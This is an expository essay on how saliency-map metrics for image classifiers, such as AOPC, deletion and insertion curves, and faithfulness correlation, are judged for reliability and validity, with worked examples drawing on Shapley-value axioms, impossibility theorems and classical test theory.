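# Reliability and validity of saliency metrics

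## Saliency maps and the metrics that score them

A saliency map scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the output. Researchers mostly make them for image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. If a classifier returns 0.90 for "dog", the map might colour the muzzle red and leave the lawn blank. Similar maps exist for the words of a document or the columns of a loan application, where people more often call the method feature attribution.

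A saliency method takes a model, an input and the model's output, and produces a map. A saliency metric takes the map and produces a score, which should reflect how good the map is. In what follows, reliability and validity are properties of the metric.

Anyone who uses saliency maps needs such a metric because the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features and 0 no relation. Sarpong and Commey attribute the disagreement to the mathematical choices built into every method, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They may well be right, but a doctor with two conflicting maps still has to choose between them.

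### Four methods and a control

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychology to saliency metrics. They compared four saliency methods using one small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The gradient method, which they call sensitivity analysis, measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, ignoring whether the output would rise or fall. Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score back through the network, dividing it up at each layer by comparison with a reference point. SHAP, which is based on cooperative game theory, estimates each feature's average contribution across subsets of the other features.

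They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using the model. Its maps look much like real saliency maps but contain no information about the model, so a high score for them suggests a problem with the metric.

### Fidelity

The metrics are meant to measure fidelity, which is how well a map agrees with the way the model works. Many papers use the word "faithfulness" instead, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the literature treats the two words as synonyms.

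A saliency map can have high fidelity and still look odd, because it shows what the classifier relies on, which may be the background or something missing from the image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit looks tidy, but it does not show what separates a 3 from an 8. Their more useful map marks the horizontal bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

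Mathematical axioms alone also cannot show that a saliency method works. Researchers have proposed, for example, that the scores should add up to the output, that similar inputs should get similar maps, and that two networks computing the same function should get the same map. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a method that gives every pixel an equal share can meet all three axioms and still be useless.

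Researchers have no correct map to compare a saliency map against, so they run experiments based on a substitute assumption that destroying a pixel should lower the output if the pixel matters and have little effect if it doesn't. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, call this "a proxy notion of importance". Nearly every metric below relies on it.

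### Removing pixels in order

Samek and colleagues destroyed the image step by step, in the order the map gave, and recorded the output after each step. They worked in blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, filled each block with random colours, and stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. Starting with the block that the map scores highest is called most relevant first, or MoRF. Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, AOPC:

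$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $f$ is the classifier's output for the class in question, and $L$ is the number of steps. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC is thus the average drop in output, relative to the original image, over the replacement steps.

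This example uses a made-up image with four regions and an output of 0.90. The second row of figures uses the reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF).

| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, MoRF | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Under MoRF, the falls from 0.90 are 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, which add up to 2.10. Dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.42. Under LeRF, the falls add up to 0.92, so the AOPC is about 0.18. A good map should score high under MoRF and low under LeRF, as this one does.

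LeRF is ambiguous when a saliency method gives some pixels negative scores, as gradient times input and SHAP do. A negative score means that the pixel counted against the class. "Least relevant" could then mean the most negative pixels or the ones closest to zero, and the two readings produce different curves. Tomsett and colleagues took the most negative pixels first.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the related deletion and insertion curves in *RISE* as a check that needs no human judges, arguing that people cannot tell by looking whether a map shows the true cause of a decision. Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first and measures the area under the output curve, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds the most relevant pixels first to a blank or blurred image, so a higher score is better.

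In the example, the deletion area is the mean of 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which is 0.375. If the removal covers all $N$ regions, AOPC equals $\frac{N}{N+1}$ times the difference between the starting output and the deletion area. Here that is $\frac{4}{5} \times (0.90 - 0.375)$, or 0.42 again. So when removal runs to the end, MoRF and deletion measure the same thing on different scales. LeRF and insertion are equivalent in the same way if both replace missing pixels with the same thing, because they then go through the same images in opposite order.

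Even the metrics' names are inconsistent. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a deletion formula that removes the lowest-ranked features first, which is LeRF under another name, although one sentence in the text describes the opposite order.

### What to put in a pixel's place

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value matters. Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the output. Tomsett and colleagues tried both random colours and the dataset mean. The mean changes the image less, but it can fail to remove anything. If every pixel along an edge turns the same average colour, the edge is still there with a different contrast. Random colours destroy more, but any replacement can produce an image unlike those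 the network trained on, and the output may fall for that reason.

Møller and colleagues measured how the choice of replacement for missing pixels affects scores on a network called ConvNeXt, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. Their own method, Ra-NEM, scored 0.466 with black, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. They add that the ranking of methods appears stable, and the three methods in that test did keep the same order under each replacement, with Ra-NEM first, RISE (the saliency method from the paper by Petsiuk and colleagues) second and Integrated Gradients third. But their main results for the same network use black for deletion and blur for insertion, and there Integrated Gradients ranks second of the three with 0.332 and RISE third with 0.253.

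### One pixel at a time

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's faithfulness score, F, does not accumulate damage. It changes one feature, records the drop in output, restores the feature and moves on to the next. For a single image,

$$F_x = \rho(R, \Delta), \qquad \Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance that the map gives feature $i$, $x_i$ is the image with only that feature changed, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The score for a method is the average of $F_x$ over all images. Suppose the four regions above have relevances of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and that replacing each alone lowers the output by 0.30, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02. The correlation is about 0.92.

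F depends on the sizes of the relevance scores, whereas AOPC depends only on their order. The two also treat redundancy differently, and neither treatment is obviously wrong. If a picture shows two identical wheels and the classifier needs only one, covering either wheel alone changes nothing, so F penalises a map that marks both. AOPC includes the drop in the classifier's score once both wheels are covered.

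### Scoring a method and scoring a map

A third approach is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker and colleagues replace the pixels that a saliency method ranks as most relevant in every training image, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy drops. This gives one accuracy figure for the method over a whole dataset, so ROAR cannot score individual maps.

AOPC and F can score either a single saliency map or a saliency method, because each is calculated for one image and then averaged across images to score the method. Published comparisons usually report the average, which suits a researcher choosing a method for general use. A doctor looking at one scan needs to know whether the map for that scan is good, and a high average is weak evidence of that if individual scores vary a lot. Tomsett and colleagues criticize earlier papers for reporting only means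 and omitting the variance.

Averages over models can mislead in the same way. Across Møller and colleagues' four networks, Ra-NEM has the best mean score, 0.494, and the runner-up has 0.455. The runner-up ran on only three of the networks, but Ra-NEM's mean on those three is still 0.49. But on the VGG16 network, Ra-NEM ranks fifth of nine, scoring 0.395 while RISE scores 0.532.

### The metrics in 2026

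These metrics are old by machine learning standards, but researchers still use them, and not only for photographs. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to 30 sales series and finds that the map's order beats random order, which is a low bar, on both tests with all five random seeds. *Shapley in Context* (2026) runs removal tests on attributions for financial text and measures the absolute change in the prediction, so a rise counts as much as a fall. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its masks with occlusion, an older method that covers parts of the image in turn. The masks score better on the area under both curves, even though occlusion's curves are steeper at the start, which depends on the few most important pixels.

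The accuracy of attributions can also matter legally. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Some proposals would use attribution methods to identify those reasons, but the law requires the lender's actual reasons.

Other researchers train maps to score well on the metrics, as in Ra-NEM. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHA, a network that learns to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion areas. On a standard image model, AHA narrowly beats TIS, a method that removes whole patches of the image, on deletion (0.138 against 0.142) but loses to it on insertion (0.611 against 0.638). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. This may explain the split, since AHA's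 maps are finer than those from TIS. After three further steps of tuning on each image, AHA beats TIS on both metrics.

A metric's validity matters more when an explainer is trained on it, because a high score then shows first of all that the training worked. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two areas "remain proxy measures of explanation quality". They also avoid training on single pixels, because the explainer could learn to exploit weaknesses specific to the network's architecture. A map could then get a good deletion score by finding pixels whose removal disrupts the network's output, whether or not the network had relied on them.

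### Reliability, validity and four views

A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under conditions that should not change them. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable but not a valid measure of weight.

Researchers hold four views on how to judge a saliency metric. Tomsett and colleagues argue that nobody can check validity without the true maps, so researchers should at least check reliability, which a valid metric must have. Others argue that a metric must be consistent and that its scores must also change when a researcher deliberately disrupts what it measures. A third view is that researchers should test metrics on cases where they already know the correct map or which of two maps is better. Finally, Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" leaves open what a map is meant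 to show about the model, and that researchers must settle and justify this before they ask how well a metric measures it.

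## Why the true saliency map is not available

Tomsett and colleagues explain that a saliency map cannot be checked against the true one because the true map is what saliency methods are meant to estimate. The true map is unavailable for two separate reasons. A trained network is too complicated for anyone to say what a given output depended on. Also, the question "how much did this pixel matter?" may have several defensible answers, even for a model that somebody understands completely.

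### Ignorance about the network

The researcher who trained a network knows all its weights and can compute its output for any image, but she has no way to express that computation as a score for each pixel. Tomsett and colleagues point out that networks combine features non-linearly, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. They add that a pixel means little without its neighbours, and convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, exploit this.

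Without the true map, researchers can compare a saliency map with a human annotation. An annotator outlines the dog in an image, and the map scores well if the pixels it highlights fall inside the outline. But the outline shows what a person would use to recognise the dog, and the network may use something else. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts disease from a watermark on an X-ray. A radiologist would outline the diseased tissue, so a map that correctly marked the watermark would score worse than one that wrongly marked the tissue. Human annotation is therefore misleading when the model has learned something its makers did not intend, which is also when a map would be most useful.

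Tomsett and colleagues also tried to obtain true saliency maps in early experiments, which they mention only in a footnote. They generated images by rules, like those psychologists use to test human visual reasoning. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex models and datasets.

### The Challenge of Unverifiability

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) argues that a saliency metric's scores can't be checked without a correct map. Test images have labels, so a researcher can count a classifier's mistakes, but counting a saliency map's mistakes would require a correct map to serve as the label, and there isn't one. If a metric gives a map 0.8, there is no independent fact about the map's quality to check that score against. The paper calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

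An experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits pasted onto photographs illustrates the practical problem. It used two metrics, both supposed to measure faithfulness, to score maps from three saliency methods. One metric ranked the gradient method first and the other ranked it last. Someone who had the correct maps could work out which metric was wrong, or whether both were.

The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks, though. A post office scale weighs parcels whose weight nobody knows, and people trust the readings because somebody has tested the scale with standard weights. An unchecked input leads to an uncheckable score only if there are no standard weights. So the argument depends on there being no model, anywhere, whose correct map a researcher could know. Hedström and colleagues do consider this. They warn that even when researchers plant the relevant features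 in the data, or experts mark them, the network may have reached its decision some other way, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would give true labels. (Researchers who test metrics on small transparent models believe that they have such knowledge.)

### A function with three inputs

Suppose, then, that somebody does have perfect knowledge. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

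where each input is 0 or 1, and OR equals 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. This table contains everything there is to know about it.

| | $x_3 = 0$ | $x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0,\ x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 0$ | 1 | 1.4 |
| $x_1 = 0,\ x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1.4 |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1.4 |

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), the output is 1.4, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The first two features are redundant, like the two identical wheels described earlier.

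One way to make a map is to remove each feature on its own and record how much the output falls. Removing only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ leaves the output at 1.4, because the other feature keeps the OR at 1. Removing only $x_3$ lowers the output to 1.0. The map is therefore (0, 0, 0.4).

Another way is to use Shapley values. This method starts with every feature at its replacement value, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. In this example, whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is switched first adds 1, and the later one adds nothing. Each is switched first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. The third feature always adds 0.4, so the map is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

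So $x_3$ is the most important feature on one map and the least important on the other. Studying $f$ for longer would not resolve this, because the table already describes $f$ completely. The maps differ because the first measures the loss if one feature alone went missing, while the second measures each feature's share of the 1.4.

Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this pattern. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) considers two representations inside a language model that play the same critical role when only one is necessary. Removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, which the paper considers a flaw of removal because both are important. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) analyzes the same game with two identical models as the players. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, which the paper considers a flaw of the Shapley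 value because either model is redundant given the other. The conclusions differ because the first paper aims to credit contribution and the second to find what is dispensable. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes contribution from redundancy, and detects redundancy by replacing the Shapley average with a minimum. In the OR example, that would bring $x_1$ and $x_2$ back down to zero.

Shanklin and colleagues give a lending example in which the same choice as in the OR of two bits has consequences for an applicant. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect, so the four factors get 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.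 Measuring how much the score falls when each factor is corrected alone gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the notice would list short credit history and high utilization instead. If the lender had the wrong utilization figure, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

Here single replacement assigns more importance to the interacting features than Shapley values do, whereas in the OR example it assigns less. The two methods agree when a function only adds up the separate effects of its features. Their disagreement comes from interactions between features, which are common in neural networks.

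### Why axioms do not settle it

Listing the properties that any correct map should have may not identify the true map, because the equal-share map that Tomsett and colleagues describe could still qualify. That map is useless, since anyone could draw it without looking at how the features affect the output. In the OR example, it gives each feature about 0.47, and these scores add up to the output, as one popular axiom requires. The scores from single removal fail this axiom because they add up to only 0.4, although each is exactly the effect of removing that feature.

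Stronger axioms do rule out the equal-share map. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss four standard ones:

- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, where the baseline is the input with every feature at its replacement value.
- Linearity: the map for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their maps.
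- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values, get equal scores.

If features are either present or absent, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Symmetry is needed here because a method that always switches features on in the same order satisfies the other three. For the product of three features that are all 1, with 0 as the replacement value, that method gives the last feature all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also gives a counterexample to the idea that symmetry is redundant.

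Efficiency favors (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), but it also assumes a particular question. Sundararajan and Najmi call it "part of the framing of the attribution problem", which for them is to divide up the whole difference. Someone who wants to know what would happen without $x_1$ is not asking for that division, so efficiency gives them no reason to prefer these values.

Even people who want to divide up the difference don't get a unique answer. When features can vary continuously, as pixel brightness does, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi show that adding another axiom can leave only one method, but which one depends on the axiom added. They start from linearity, dummy, symmetry and the requirement that units of measurement make no difference. If we also require that raising a feature never lowers its score when the function never falls as that feature rises,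 then, apart from some technical conditions, the only method left is Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with a fixed replacement value for each missing feature. If we instead require scores to be proportional to the features' values whenever the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, the only method left is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

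Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley can disagree on very simple functions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_2$, the smaller input. By Sundararajan and Najmi's own definition, Baseline Shapley should give 0.5 to each feature, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features take their actual values. They mistakenly print 2.5 and −1.5, the values obtained by leaving an absent feature out of the minimum rather than setting it to 0. The attributions therefore depend heavily on how "absent" is defined. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that neither method's attribution is obviously superior in this example.

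Versions of the Shapley value also differ in how they define a feature's absence. One version averages the model's output over training examples that match the input on the features still present. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a linear model of diabetes that ignores seven of its ten features. It gave those seven features non-zero scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Other definitions give different results. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) requires changes in the output to be proportional to the features' scores. For differentiable classifiers on continuous data, this leads to either the gradient or a method based on an inferior approximation of the classifier. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines relevance using sets of features that represent the reason for a prediction, and reports that Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant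 by this definition above relevant ones. "Refutation" seems too strong to me, since the result establishes a conflict between two definitions of relevance.

### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns whether a person who sees only the map can tell how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the model's output. The theorem does not rule out a correct map, although the paper's title might suggest that it does.

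The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Complete" means the same as "efficient", with the baseline output averaged if there are several baseline inputs. "Linear" has a narrower meaning than before, which is that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the local behaviours being considered with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks can do.

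The user has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both taken for the worst model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule based only on the map,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

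A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

A model with one input is enough to see why. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. Completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(x) = x$, the score is 1 and the output is rising. A second model climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Its output at 1 is also 1, so it gets the same score, but its output is falling. Models with the same local behaviour can also get different scores. If the first model stays the same between 0.9 and 1.1 but bends outside that range so that $f(0) = 3$, its score drops to −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that any score can go with any local behaviour.

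This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it depends on. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a family of simple polynomials, for which the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on two practical tasks. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method they tried on images was comparable to guessing.

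The SHAP scores are still correct as SHAP scores. In the one-input example, 1 is the correct share of the output for both models, but reading it as a slope is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient gives the correct slope for sufficiently small changes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter test to the gradient in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if learning it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point rules out many candidates, but the remaining set is as complex as before. SHAP is uninformative in the same sense for decision trees of unrestricted depth. A correct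 explanation can therefore reveal very little about the rest of the function. Both methods become informative under extra assumptions. The gradient does if the function's gradients and curvature are limited, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Retraining can produce equally good models that rely on different features, so a ranking that is right for one may be wrong for the next. This matters to a lender who retrains every month, but it does not rule out a correct map of one fixed model. The paper also says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both.

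### What would remove each obstacle

If researchers could trace how a network gets from pixels to an output, they could compare a saliency map with what they found. For some definitions of relevance, they don't need to understand the network. Suppose relevance means the fall in output when one pixel alone turns black. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so 1,025 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered image, give the exact map. Exact Shapley values would take too much computation for that many pixels, but averaging over a sample of pixel orderings gives an estimate. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly obtained the right answers for their experiments by running each model on 20 altered copies of an input.

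Lack of knowledge is therefore a smaller part of the problem than the Challenge of Unverifiability implies. Much of the difficulty is that nobody has defined what the correct map should show, and once that is defined, finding the map may only require enough computing time. Lack of knowledge is still a serious obstacle if the map is meant to reflect the network's internal steps, because different internal steps can produce the same outputs.

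Choosing between (0, 0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) requires a definition of relevance, however much is known. The definition must specify what replaces a missing feature and how to treat features that act together. Until one is chosen, a low metric score could mean that the map is wrong about the model, or only that the map and the metric define relevance differently.

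## What validity requires of reliability, and why the reverse fails

Tomsett and colleagues write that a valid metric "must" be reliable, citing a psychology textbook. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of their reliability tests, also calls reliability a necessary condition for validity. The argument comes from classical test theory, a statistical theory of exam and questionnaire scores that dates back to work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. The short proof supports a weaker claim than "must" suggests.

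### The square-root bound

Suppose a metric fills removed pixels with random colours, so that scoring the same map twice gives two slightly different numbers. Classical test theory treats each observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average that the map would get if someone rescored it endlessly, and the error is the gap between one particular score and that average. Errors therefore average zero for every map, which means that they can't correlate with the true scores across maps. The variance of the observed scores is then the sum of two variances, and reliability, $r$, is the true-score share of the total:

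$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Nobody observes $T$, but under the theory's assumptions $r$ also equals the correlation between two parallel sets of scores (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). A researcher can therefore estimate $r$ by scoring every map twice.

Now take a criterion $Y$, such as the actual fidelity of each map, and assume that it is unrelated to the errors. The errors then contribute nothing to the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, so

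$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = \mathrm{corr}(T,Y)\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \mathrm{corr}(T,Y)\,\sqrt{r}$$

Since $\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$ lies between −1 and 1, the correlation between the metric and the criterion can't be further from zero than $\sqrt{r}$.

| Reliability | Possible correlation with fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.49 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
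| 0.81 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 |

At a reliability of 0.25, three quarters of the variance in the scores is noise, and their correlation with fidelity can't exceed 0.5. At a reliability of 1 there is no noise, but the correlation can still be anything from −1 to 1. Validity therefore requires reliability but isn't guaranteed by it. Random error caps the correlation at $\sqrt{r}$, but removing the error doesn't change $\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$, which depends on what the metric responds to.

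Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, gives Spearman's fuller formula, which also allows for random error in the criterion. The observed correlation equals the correlation between the two sets of true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Trafimow also uses the formula to infer reliability from an observed correlation. If two measures correlate at 0.7, the product of their reliabilities must be at least 0.49, even if nobody has estimated either one. So if a metric's scores correlated at 0.7 with the known fidelity of a set of maps, a researcher could conclude, without a separate reliability check, that the metric's reliability on those maps was at least 0.49.

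### What counts as a true score

The name "true score" is misleading, because it refers only to the long-run average of the instrument's readings. Lee and Harris reject the "platonic" reading, in which the true score is the quantity the test's makers had in mind. A person who weighs 70 kilograms has a true score of 73 on the bathroom scale described earlier. The extra three kilograms are part of $T$, so they don't affect reliability.

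Readings that are all three kilograms too high still correlate perfectly with weight, so the derivation above does not account for constant bias. Similarly, a metric that overrated every map by the same amount would still rank the maps correctly. Bias becomes a problem when it varies from map to map. Lee and Harris give the example of a maths test on which scores depend partly on verbal skill. A pupil who reads poorly loses marks on every version of that test, so the loss is part of her true score, and differences in reading ability add to the variance that counts as reliable.

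A change that makes a saliency metric more reliable can also make it less valid, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a metric's scores consist of fidelity, with a variance of 1, and random error, also with a variance of 1. Its reliability is 0.5, and its correlation with fidelity is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. The designer then adds a bonus for sharp-looking maps, with a variance of 2 and no relation to fidelity. The repeatable variance is now 3 out of 4, so reliability rises to 0.75, while the correlation with fidelity falls to 0.5.

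A score can also be reliable without depending on fidelity at all. Suppose a metric runs an edge detector over the image and scores a saliency map by its correlation with the edges. Every rerun gives the same number, so the reliability is 1. But the calculation doesn't use the model, so a given map would keep its score if the trained network were replaced by one with random weights, even though the map might no longer have anything to do with how the network works. If three maps have edge scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and fidelities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the metric's correlation with fidelity is −1. For a network that relied on outlines, the correlation might be close to 1, and the scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell the two cases apart.

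As far as I know, no one has proposed this metric, but AOPC in LeRF order has some of the same fault. Tomsett and colleagues found that the best LeRF scores went to plain edge detection and to deep Taylor decomposition, which produces similar maps. They attribute this to the low relevance such maps give to large patches of even colour, since setting those patches to the dataset mean removes little that the classifier needs. Edge detection scored well on image after image without using the network, so the metric made a consistent error, which raises its reliability coefficient.

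*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) also points out that, when the true score is defined this way, every test measures its own true score perfectly. If a researcher defined fidelity as whatever AOPC reports on average, AOPC would be valid by definition, and the edge metric would be just as valid for "fidelity" defined as its own average score. The paper describes this as a consequence of operationalism, the practice of identifying a concept with the procedure that measures it. To claim more than validity by definition, a researcher has to say what the scores should correspond to outside the scoring procedure.

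### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that the criterion is uncorrelated with the errors. If fidelity is a fixed property of a map and a model, this assumption holds because the errors average zero for each map. It can fail when the criterion is another metric. Suppose a researcher replaces every pixel with a random colour, in MoRF order, and calculates both AOPC and the deletion area from the same run. For maps of a single image, the two sets of scores have a correlation of −1, however noisy they are, because they contain the same noise. The bound doesn't apply here, and the correlation is not evidence that either metric is valid.

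Researchers also have to decide what counts as repeating the measurement, and Lee and Harris stress that no answer is universally correct. An examiner can test the same pupils with new questions, on another day, or both, and the coefficients are not interchangeable because each reflects different sources of error. They describe an investigator who wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions, possibly on another date, but reports a coefficient from one sitting. That coefficient leaves out variation between days, so it probably overstates the reliability she wants to measure.

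A researcher could test a saliency metric's reliability by redrawing the random colours, changing the replacement value, retraining the network or using other images. A metric that fills pixels with the dataset mean gives the same result on every rerun, so its reliability over reruns is 1 and the bound on its validity rules out nothing. The same metric might be much less reliable across replacement values. Tomsett and colleagues set aside test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs, because their saliency methods and network were deterministic.

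Suppose scores vary a lot depending on whether the removed pixels turn black, grey or random, so the reliability coefficient across these versions is low. The bound then limits the validity of a score whose replacement value is chosen at random, but not the validity of the version with black pixels, which has its own true scores and might be highly valid. If the versions agree poorly, they can't all be highly valid, but one of them still could be.

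Reliability also depends on the set of maps. If the maps are similar in quality, with a true-score variance of 1, and the error variance is 3, the reliability is 0.25. If adding some terrible maps raises the true-score variance to 27, the reliability rises to 0.9, although the metric is as noisy as before. A coefficient computed on one collection of maps may therefore be a poor estimate of the metric's reliability on another.

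Tomsett and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha to check whether a metric ranks saliency methods the same way on every image, but alpha can't simply replace $r$ in the formula. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes the calculation: the methods are ranked within each image, the ranks are treated as ordinal data, and the disagreement between images is compared with the disagreement expected by chance. The result is not a share of variance. It can be negative, and then has no real square root, and it doesn't reflect how far apart the original scores were. If different methods really do work best on different images, alpha counts that as disagreement too. So an alpha of 0.25 doesn't cap a metric's correlation with fidelity at 0.5.

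A similar mistake is possible with ordinary exams. Johnson, in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, cites evidence that when two versions of a test are not equivalent, the reliability coefficient goes down but the test's correlations with other traits don't. Using that coefficient in Spearman's formula would overestimate the correlation between true scores, and a cap on validity based on the coefficient would be too low.

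### When more reliability means less validity

The psychologist Jane Loevinger argued in 1954 that making a measure more reliable can make it less valid, even though reliability sets the upper bound on validity. She named this problem the attenuation paradox. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces it to the 1940s. In 1946 the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker considered a test whose questions are all equally difficult. If every question becomes perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one will pass them all, and the only possible scores are zero and full marks. Each pupil would get the same score again a week later, but the test would no longer separate excellent pupils from fairly good ones.

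A small example shows the same thing for a saliency metric. Four maps have fidelities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric reports each fidelity with a random error of +0.4 or −0.4. To remove the fluctuation, its designer reports only whether the score is above 2.5.

| | Numerical score | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.6 or 1.4 | fail |
| Map 2 | 1.6 or 2.4 | fail |
| Map 3 | 2.6 or 3.4 | pass |
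| Map 4 | 3.6 or 4.4 | pass |
| Reliability | 0.89 | 1 |
| Correlation with fidelity | 0.94 | 0.89 |

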